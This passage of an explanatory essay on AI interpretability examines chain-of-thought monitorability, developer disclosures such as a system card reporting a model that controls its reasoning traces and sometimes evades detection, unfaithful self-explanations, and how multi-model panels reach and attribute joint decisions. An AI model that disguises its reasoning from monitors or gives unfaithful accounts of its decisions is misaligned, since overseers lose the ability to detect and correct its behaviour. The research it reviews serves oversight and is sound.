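Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need written reasoning to reach its answer without needing it to use the factor that a monitor is looking for. Suppose a model diagnosing a patient needs written reasoning to convert the laboratory values into familiar units. It might then combine the result with the patient's age in a single pass, so age could influence the answer without the model having to reason about it in writing.

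They tested this on thyroid disease, where the model had to choose among ten conditions using 22 facts about a patient. For each fact, they sampled up to two thousand traces with it in the file and as many without it. They used the difference in accuracy to work out a minimum for how often the fact had influenced a correct diagnosis:

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

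If the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the patient's sex in the file and 40 per cent without it, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. A monitorable set of traces should present sex as a factor at least that often. Bürger and colleagues therefore divided the share π of correct traces that did so by R, capping the result at 1:

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

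If sex influenced at least 20 per cent of the correct answers but only 2 per cent of the traces used it as a reason, the score would be 0.1. Another version of the score, meant to ensure that the written reasoning was necessary, covers only patients for whom the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the right diagnosis without it.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of these correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. The model couldn't reach the diagnosis without the text, so it can't have been justifying a diagnosis it already had. In a second medical test with 48 possible diagnoses, the traces also rarely gave sex or age as a reason.

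The model may have taken the patient's sex into account at the end, as in the example about age. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without that fact and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, left the trace and its activations unchanged, and made the model answer at that point. If sex could affect the answer separately from the written reasoning, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced only about 7 per cent, and about 14 per cent for thyroxine.

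So the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model wrote in its trace, but a reader wouldn't find that influence there. This can happen if the patient's sex makes the model slightly more likely to pursue one diagnosis at many points in the trace. Each sentence looks reasonable, and none has to mention the patient's sex. A postcode could affect a loan decision in the same way.

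The third step of the argument therefore fails for at least some influences. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a factor requires many consecutive passes devoted mainly to it, as long as the text stays legible and training hasn't pushed the model to disguise its reasoning. A complicated plan to deceive an auditor might require that many passes, but a bias against a district probably wouldn't, so the argument is more reassuring about elaborate misconduct than about the discrimination that worries the bank's lawyers.

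The experiments were also limited to harmless tasks and to models with at most 31 billion weights. The score measures a large set of traces, so it can't show which individual diagnoses the patient's sex influenced. A model would also score well by listing every fact in the file as a reason, though such a list would be useless to a reader.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

In July 2025, according to TNW (2026), a technology news site, around forty researchers from the main AI companies and elsewhere asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. They also wanted developers to weigh those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, turned this general request into five conditions for monitoring to work, with something for developers to report about each:

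| Condition | A way it can fail | What developers would report |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and complex reasoning needs it | The model reasons in its activations instead | Outside experts' access to raw traces and details of the architecture |
| People can read it | The wording drifts into a private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the computation | The model justifies an answer it already has | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
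| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| The trace adds something to watching actions | The trace is too uninformative | Monitoring results with and without the trace |

Hint experiments detect only some failures of faithfulness, so researchers need several kinds of test. A model's reasoning trace might help it compute without describing what it is computing. Researchers can test for that by altering the trace and seeing whether performance changes as expected. The trace could also hold information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing it would make the model do worse.

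Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. All three fully reported the last item in the table and only partly reported the other four. Their definitions and tests differ too much for close comparison, and outsiders can't reproduce most of the results.

The most detailed and most worrying recent disclosure is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI used tests that its own researchers, Guan, Wang and colleagues, developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In these tests, a monitor tries to detect whether a planted change influenced an answer, which steps a model took, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor is given the trace alone, the actions alone, or everything.

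Monitors that saw only the trace did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. The difference largely disappeared on longer traces, with some exceptions. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions while the trace gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so on this point the answer was more informative than the trace.

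OpenAI also measured how well each model could follow instructions about the form of its trace, such as writing only in lowercase. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. A model that can't control its trace can't easily disguise its reasoning there, so Astra's greater control makes its traces much less reassuring, though it doesn't make them unfaithful. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, which gives some support to the argument from necessity as it applies to deliberate concealment.

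However, the first premise of that argument has weakened, because Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

Press reports attribute part of the change to a "looped transformer", which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Such a model could do more reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reports. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's increased control over its traces, and it is still investigating the cause.

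OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because other tests suggested that it behaved better. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Some of that drop could be due to the monitor having a less informative trace to read, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI's evaluations indicate that monitors can recognise many highly destructive actions without a trace. The trace matters more for subtle cases, such as telling a deliberate failure from an honest one.

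According to Davies and Bearman's summary, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed smaller changes. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning traces than Mythos Preview. It keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models but described its traces as legible and informative. After adjusting for trace length, it found that Argon had no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests.

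These disclosures make the decline easier to see, but they don't oblige anyone to reverse it. Davies and Bearman take Astra's release as a sign that the risk of damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### Asking the model about itself

The bank could also skip the trace and ask the model afterwards why it refused the loan. The model generates its reply in new passes, and it may do so from general knowledge about loans, without using anything from the computation that produced the decision.

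When Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed that it had instead used two parallel calculations. The model presumably learned its explanation from textbooks, which describe addition the same way.

A correct description wouldn't prove much either, since the model might have guessed it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore looked for a fact about a model's activations that the model could not work out from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation that contained no clues to the concept, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

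Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also added the matching concept to its earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore seems to have depended partly on those earlier activations.

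Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) repeated the injection experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and got the same 20 per cent. But performance fell sharply when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was better at judging the injection's strength, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Judging strength may be a cruder ability, closer to noticing a disturbance than to identifying it.

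Even a much higher success rate would not show that a model can report its reasons. The models Lindsey tested had to detect one injected concept, at a strength chosen to make it detectable. To explain why an applicant was refused, a model would have to identify which of many ordinary activations affected its answer. A reply that her postcode played no part may only mean that the model failed to detect the influence, as Opus 4.1 failed to detect four in five injected concepts. Jacobian lens readings could give the investigator a reason to doubt the reply, but they wouldn't settle the matter without an intervention.

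A model's account of itself can still be useful if it helps predict what the model will do. Davies and Bearman cite a 2026 evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, in which the models' explanations of their answers helped to predict their behaviour. The bank could ask its model what it would have answered if the applicant had lived in another district, then change the postcode and run the model again to check.

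## What makes a conclusion joint

The bank now replaces its single model with a panel of three models. The panel refuses an applicant, and the bank sends her one letter. The investigator has to work out how the three models produced one decision.

A joint conclusion is an answer or action that depends on the outputs of more than one system. If a bank runs three models but its software reads only the first one's answer, the conclusion isn't joint.

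### Four ways to reach one answer

| Form | Where the decision forms | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | In each member separately, then in the rule that counts their answers | The individual answers and the rule |
| Hand-off | Along a chain, where each member works from what the previous one passed on | The messages passed, without whatever a member left out |
| Discussion | In the members, as they read one another's comments | The comments, but usually not what each member would have answered without them |
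| Shared memory | In the members, as they retrieve what others have stored | The memory's latest contents, plus earlier versions if the software logs them |

A vote is the easiest joint conclusion to reconstruct. In a hand-off, the first model might summarise the application as "one missed payment" and omit the applicant's explanation that her bank had frozen her account by mistake. The last model would then refuse her for a reason that is sensible given the summary it received. The investigator has to compare the summary with the file to find the omission.

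Shared memory adds a problem of timing, because one agent can overwrite a note after another has acted on it. Suppose one agent notes that an applicant's income is unverified, a second reads the note and refuses the application, and a third then verifies the income and overwrites the note. Anyone who opens the memory afterwards will find a verified income and a refusal, but not the note that led to the refusal.

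Real systems often mix these forms. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a planning agent splits up a task and stores intermediate results in a shared memory, and another agent fetches outside data before the system assembles an answer. They warn that small early errors can spread through every step that depends on them.

### A refusal without a shared reason

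Even a simple vote can produce a conclusion that is hard to explain. Suppose the bank grants a loan only if the applicant has both a sufficient income and a clean record, and the three members judge her as follows:

| Member | Sufficient income? | Clean record? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

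Each member has applied the bank's policy correctly. Most find the applicant's income sufficient and most find her record clean, yet most vote to refuse her. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The letter can't truthfully give her income or her record as the panel's reason, because two of the three members found her income sufficient and two found her record sufficient. It could truthfully state that one member objected to her record and another to her income. That would explain the refusal and show her what would have changed it, since winning over either B or C would have been enough. But that explanation consists of two members' reasons and the counting rule, and there was no reason that the panel as a whole accepted. If the bank asks a fourth model to explain the decision in one clear paragraph, the model may well supply a reason that the majority rejected.

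### List and Pettit's theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when two or more members judge two independent propositions, their conjunction ("she meets both conditions") and the negations of all three:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and logically coherent.
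- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the panel's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the panel accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

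The proof for the loan panel starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of members who accept a proposition matters, and that the same numbers suffice for every proposition. Two members accept that her income is sufficient, and two accept that her record is clean. If two are enough, the panel accepts both conditions and must therefore accept that she meets both. But two members also accept that she does *not* meet both, so the panel contradicts itself.

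Suppose instead that two members are not enough. The panel then has to accept that her income is insufficient. Only one member believes this, so one must be enough. But one member also believes that she meets both conditions, so the panel has to accept that too, which is another contradiction.

The bank can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions, and its choice affects whether the applicant gets the loan. If it gives up systematicity, it can have the members vote separately on her income and her record and derive the decision from the results, in which case she gets the loan. Or it can have them vote only on the decision, in which case she doesn't, and the panel takes no position on her income or record. If the bank gives up anonymity and follows A as its most reliable member, she gets the loan.

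If the bank requires unanimity, it gives up completeness. The members agree on nothing here, so the bank would have to send her file to a person. The bank could instead give up universal domain and hope that such combinations of judgments never arise. Majority voting is consistent, for example, if one can line the members up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. But the bank can't make the members' judgments line up this way.

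### An answer that neither member could know

In the discursive dilemma, every member has an opinion about the final decision. But a group can also reach an answer that no single member had any information about.

Suppose the bank splits its discrepancy check between two agents. One reads only the application form, the other reads only the credit report, and each answers yes or no to whether the applicant has other debts. A program flags the file if their answers differ. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Knowing either answer alone then leaves the chance of a flag at 50 per cent, but knowing both is enough to determine whether the file is flagged.

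This limits what an investigator can find by examining the members separately. No probe trained to predict the flag from either agent's activations alone would do better than chance, because the information exists only once something compares the two answers.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure this. Call the two agents' answers X₁ and X₂, and the outcome Y. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit settles a fair yes-or-no question. The method divides the information that the two answers carry about the outcome into four parts:

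$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$$

Redundancy (Red) is information that either answer supplies on its own. Unique information (Un) comes from only one of the answers, and synergy (Syn) is available only from the two together. In the example, each answer alone carries 0 bits and the pair carries 1, so the whole bit is synergy if none of these parts can be negative. If both agents had read the same document and the flag depended only on that document, the whole bit would be redundancy.

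*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with letters. An encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it convey a message only together, while two copies of an unencrypted letter each convey the whole message.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose synergy as a test of the common claim that a group of models is more than the sum of its parts. By their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

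### Ten models guessing a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the ten numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and weren't told how many others there were. After each round they were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group does better when its members behave differently from one another.

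He ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He measured how much two agents' current guesses together predicted about both of their next guesses, beyond what either predicted alone. He also tested whether the group's current error predicted more about its later error than the total of what each agent's guess predicted separately.

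Both tests found synergy in all three conditions. But in the test on group error, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups.

The instruction to think about others made the guesses of any three agents much more informative about the group's next error. But the three agents' guesses together predicted that error no better than those of the best pair among them, so even with this instruction Riedl didn't find coordination that required three agents at once. Success rates were about the same in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs a shared aim as well as members who contribute different things.

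The agents in this game exchanged no messages, so synergy can't show that they reasoned together. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property that also arises in very simple systems. He used only one task, which he chose because it rewards complementary behaviour.

### Disputes about the measure

The three equations above contain four unknowns, so researchers have to define one part before calculating the others. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 ways to do this, with no consensus on which is best.

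The choice of redundancy measure can change the result. Suppose two agents each choose yes or no at random, independently of each other, and then repeat their own choice in the next round. Together, their current choices carry two bits of information about their next ones. Intuitively, both bits are unique, one to each agent. But as Liardi and colleagues explain, Williams and Beer's original measure counts one bit as redundant in cases like this. The equations then count the other bit as synergy, even though the agents never interacted.

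Riedl used this measure for his test on pairs of agents. He compared the results with shuffled data that kept each agent's own pattern over time but broke the alignment between agents, which should remove much of the problem. As a further check, he used a different measure that he describes as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But solving the equations for synergy gives

$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - I(X_1; Y) - I(X_2; Y) + \mathrm{Red}$$

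so overestimating redundancy raises the estimate of synergy. The comparison with shuffled data is therefore the more convincing safeguard.

The decomposition has more serious problems with larger groups. For example, two random bits and a third that records whether they differ contain only two bits of information together, because any two of them determine the remaining one. But *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, under standard assumptions, the decomposition produces three parts of one bit each, which add up to more than the whole. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals. These problems can arise with the bank's panel, which has three members.

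Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that three basic properties of ordinary information can't all hold once the information is divided into parts. The properties are that amounts are never negative, that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and that information about a compound outcome can be added up step by step (the chain rule).

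Riedl and Rosas accept that analysts have to choose the measure, what counts as a part, which outcome matters and over what period. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result survives different ones. They also argue that the distinction between redundancy and synergy is useful even when nobody can calculate either exactly. The bank would probably do best to use the distinction without calculating either. The file-flagging example is clear without any calculation, but a synergy score for a real panel would depend heavily on the chosen definition of synergy.

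### How many opinions a panel contains

Redundancy is useful because three members who can each spot a bad application are safer than one. But the extra members add less safety if they all make the same mistakes.

Suppose each member refuses 80 per cent of the applicants it should refuse and 20 per cent of those it should approve. One refusal then quadruples the odds that the applicant should be refused. If the members err independently, three refusals multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If they always give the same answer, the bank still sees three refusals, but the second and third add no evidence, so the odds only quadruple.

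Statisticians summarise partial dependence with an effective number of members. If n members make equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then averaging their estimates reduces the random error as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For five agents with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding more agents of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The formula is exact for averages of estimates but only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

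Language models' errors overlap considerably. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 60 per cent figure is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so the bank can't assume that models from three suppliers give it three independent opinions. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kohli (2026), that panels of models acting as judges have far fewer effective votes than members.

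### Debate against a plain vote

These figures are for models that answer separately. Letting the models talk to each other could help if they correct one another's mistakes, or hurt if they copy those mistakes.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two arrangements on seven sets of test questions. In the plain vote, five copies of a model answered separately and the most common answer won. In the debates, the copies then read other members' answers and revised their own over two, three or five rounds before voting. The researchers also varied who could read whom. These are the average scores, with the best debate arrangement for each model:

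| Model | One copy alone | Best debate | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

Most of the benefit of a debate therefore came from having several answers to count. With Qwen, however, every form of debate slightly beat the vote on questions about professional medicine, and debates between copies told to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer did better still.

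Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for each possible answer, and each time it sees another agent give an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on "refuse" and 2 on "approve", so its belief in "refuse" is 3/5. If its colleague has the same belief, it will say "refuse" with probability 3/5, which raises the agent's belief to 4/6, and otherwise lowers it to 3/6. On average, the belief afterwards is

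$$\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{4}{6} + \frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{6} = \frac{3}{5}$$

which is where it started. A process like this, in which the expected next value always equals the present one, is called a martingale. The agents may drift towards agreement, but they are as likely to agree on a wrong answer as their initial beliefs imply.

However, agents in this model only count answers, so it leaves out the usual case for debate, which is that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. The main support for the model is therefore the experimental finding that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, and that finding doesn't cover every case. On simple arithmetic, a plain vote among copies of Qwen was right 99 per cent of the time. After three rounds in which every copy read all the others, the vote was right only 67 per cent of the time, while one copy working alone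 was right 81 per cent of the time.

When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any correct answer they gave, debate clearly beat a plain vote on the agents' first answers, but this method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Two practical versions that favoured the majority's answer improved the debates, but on average they still did slightly worse than the vote.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared groups of three agents that debated with control groups, where each agent reconsidered its answer for as many rounds without seeing the others' answers. Debate improved accuracy over the vote by about one percentage point in two of three models, and by less in the third, where the result could be due to chance. But the debating groups were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more likely than the control groups to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. The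 researchers estimate that three agents that debate are worth roughly one independent voter.

This would be a problem for a bank that sends only split decisions to a human reviewer. Debate would make its panel a little more accurate at best, but more of the remaining mistakes would be unanimous, so no human would review them.

### Whether the discussion formed the decision

If the bank's panel talks before it refuses someone, the decision seems to form in the comments. To test this, Batra and colleagues took cases where an agent changed its answer after reading the others and made the agent answer before it wrote any reasoning of its own. On Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for agents that changed their answers without seeing anyone else's. The gap was similar on Gemma-4-E4B and smaller on Llama 3.1-8B.

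So in many of these cases, the agent changed its answer because of what it read, and what it wrote afterward mostly justified the change. The discussion did form the decision, but someone reading the transcript would probably mistake the agent's explanation for the point where it changed its mind.

The researchers also blocked the agent's attention to the other agents' comments. This removed essentially all of the measured influence in two of the models but left about a fifth of it in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of that model's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of using ordinary attention, so an investigator who traced only attention would miss that route.

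On matters of opinion, discussion seems to change much less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. Members told to be friendly expressed strong agreement in at least 70 per cent of their replies, while those told to be hostile did so in fewer than 20 per cent. Yet members ended with the option they had chosen at the start in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, so they had mostly made their decisions before the discussion.

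Members of a team are more likely to change their answers when they are outnumbered. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which tested agents on logic puzzles, found that majority pressure made them less likely to correct mistakes independently. The result depended on the mix of right and wrong answers the team started with.

An agent that gives in may also still represent the grounds for its old answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer to see whether a volunteer would go along. Here, scripted messages from other agents all gave the same wrong answer to a question that required an unstated intermediate step, like the spider in the question about legs. When an agent gave in, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to read its activations and found the original intermediate step still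 there.

The experiment doesn't establish that the agent privately disagreed. Its activations also represented the intermediate step behind the majority's answer. The step behind its original answer appeared even when the researchers hid that answer, so the agent may have worked the step out again from the question. Strengthening that step brought agents back to their original answers in only two of the four models. The experiment does show that conformity can depend on a small detail of the set-up. One Qwen model adopted the majority's answer on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89 per cent when it couldn't.

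### Whether members and rules are enough

These cases support an argument that one could understand every member of a group completely without being able to explain what the group concluded:

1. A complete explanation of a member covers how it gets from whatever it receives to whatever it puts out.
2. A joint conclusion also depends on what each member receives from the others, and on the rule that combines their outputs.
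3. Two groups with identical members can differ in these respects and reach opposite conclusions about the same applicant.
4. So explaining each member need not explain the group's conclusion.

The loan panel example directly supports the third premise. The same three members make the same judgments, but the applicant gets the loan if the bank counts votes on the conditions and doesn't if it counts votes on the decision.

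A reductionist can accept all of this and reply that it proves very little, because any explanation of a vote would include how the bank counts it. Once we add the rules of interaction to the explanations of the members, nothing remains to be explained. This applies to synergy too, because the flag on the file follows from two answers and a comparison. Riedl and Rosas also report synergy between attention heads inside a single model, so having parts that matter only in combination isn't unique to groups.

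The reply seems right about what determines the conclusion. Someone who had the members, the rules, the starting inputs and every random draw could rerun the panel and get the same refusal. But rerunning a panel doesn't explain why it refused, any more than rerunning a single network does, and an investigator would need a good deal more to explain it.

He would need to know how each member responds to the comments it received, which may be unlike anything its developers tested it on. He would also need to know the rules as they actually operated. Zhu and colleagues describe systems in which an orchestrator assigns roles and directs communication during the work. If that orchestrator is itself a language model, explaining the rules also requires explaining its decisions.

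He would also have to find out which exchanges mattered. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, suggest changing the interactions between agents and observing which changes alter the group's behaviour. They are optimistic about this because the agents communicate in ordinary language, which people can read and edit. But if three members each comment three times, replacing each of the nine comments in turn and rerunning the rest of the discussion a hundred times for each would take 900 runs. Testing every pair of comments would take another 3,600, and may be necessary because if he removes B's comment about the record, C may then make the same point.

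The reductionist can explain the plain vote in two sentences. B objected to her record and C to her income. The bank counted decisions instead of conditions. The investigator could attempt such an explanation for a discussion with a shared memory only if the software had kept every comment, every version of the memory and a log of which member read what. The bank has to set up these records before the panel meets, because it can't recover an overwritten note afterwards.

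## Which system contributed what to a joint outcome

Suppose the bank kept all these records, and they show that the panel refused an applicant by three votes to none. A fourth model, which had no vote, then wrote the letter. The refusal turns out to be a mistake, and the bank wants to know which models to fix.

The fourth model is the letter's author because it wrote the words. But it had no causal influence on the decision, because the panel would have refused her whatever the letter said. A system's contribution is its share in an outcome that several systems produced together, and calculating that share requires a rule for dividing the outcome as well as facts about influence. Responsibility also depends on what someone should have done. If a credit agency supplied a wrong figure and a model passed it on accurately, the model influenced the refusal without doing anything wrong.

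### A vote that nobody decided

If A alone had voted to approve the applicant, the panel would still have refused her by two votes to one. The same is true of B and C. So each member's counterfactual effect, the change in the outcome when only that member's vote changes, is zero, even though the three votes together produced the refusal. Backup heads inside a single network cause the same problem.

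The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game, avoids this by considering every group that a member could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

N is the set of all n members, S is a group without member i, and v(S) is the outcome when only the members of S act as they did. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n members in which exactly the members of S come before i.

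For the panel, v is 1 if it refuses the loan and 0 if it grants it, and a missing member counts as a vote to approve. When the three refusals are added one at a time, only the second changes v, because it creates a majority. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of 2/6, or one third.

If only A and B had voted to refuse, changing either vote would have reversed the decision. Each would have a counterfactual effect of 1, so their effects would add up to 2 even though there was only one refusal. Their Shapley values would be one half each, because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with every member missing, which here is 1.

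However, the shares don't show how the members produced the outcome. Two agents each get half whether either could have produced it alone or both were needed (pure synergy).

### What to put in a missing member's place

The bank could also treat a missing member as not voting at all. Suppose A and B vote to refuse, C votes to approve, and the loan goes through if the vote is tied or nobody votes. The two treatments give different shares in the refusal:

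| Member | Missing members count as approving | Missing members don't vote |
|---|---|---|
| A (refuse) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B (refuse) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C (approve) | 0 | −1/3 |

The first column compares the panel with one that approves everybody. C gets no share because its vote is the same as the vote that would replace it. The second column compares the panel with smaller panels. C sometimes joins a panel of one refuser and turns a refusal into a tie, so it gets a negative share for working against the refusal. Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines, so a reported share is incomplete without its baseline.

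Negative shares can be useful. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to train teams of models, where a negative value identifies an agent that made the team do worse.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. Language models answer partly at random, so the bank would have to run each group repeatedly, and twenty runs per group would make 20,480 runs. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), another proposal for training teams, calls the exact calculation intractable and instead removes one worker agent at a time. That may be reasonable when each worker has a different job, but in the unanimous vote it would give every member zero credit.

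### Extreme events in simulated societies

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the Shapley value to single actions instead of whole agents. They studied three simulations whose agents were language models: an economy where they worked and consumed, a market where they traded, and a social network where they liked or disliked posts. The study counted an event as extreme when a measure of risk, such as the volatility of market returns, exceeded a threshold that experts chose.

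The economy had ten agents and ran for about 34 steps on average, so there were about 340 actions and at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible groups of actions. That is too many to evaluate, so Tang and colleagues estimated the values from a thousand random samples. On runs with only 20 actions, they could also calculate the exact values, and the estimates closely matched them (average cosine similarity above 0.99). For the baseline, they replaced each missing action with one that experts considered safe.

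Adding up the scores by step, by agent and by type of behaviour shows when the event originated, which agents drove it and what they did. In the economy, most of the risk had built up long before the event, with 46 to 79 per cent of the run still to go, depending on the language model. In the social network, it built up just before the event. A few types of behaviour accounted for most of the risk.

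Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives these events, but their figures support this only moderately. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally, and their averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. A group in which half the agents contributed equally and the other half contributed nothing would score 0.5.

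To check the scores, the researchers replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and reran the simulation. In the market, the risk fell by 51 to 78 per cent, more than with any rival method. In the economy, the reduction ranged from 57 per cent with one language model to 1 per cent with another, and replacing only the top three actions with the latter model raised the risk by about a third. Because this test uses the same safe actions as the scores, it can't show whether the experts chose a sensible baseline.

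### Finding the mistake behind a failure

When a team of agents fails at a task, developers usually want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for identifying both. It contains 184 transcripts of failed attempts to answer research questions, from 127 multi-agent systems. Software designed most of the systems, and people designed one, Magentic-One, whose transcripts run up to 130 steps.

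They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a transcript has several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. The agent that made it is called the "failure-responsible agent", a technical label that doesn't imply moral or legal responsibility. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of them, which they discussed until they all agreed.

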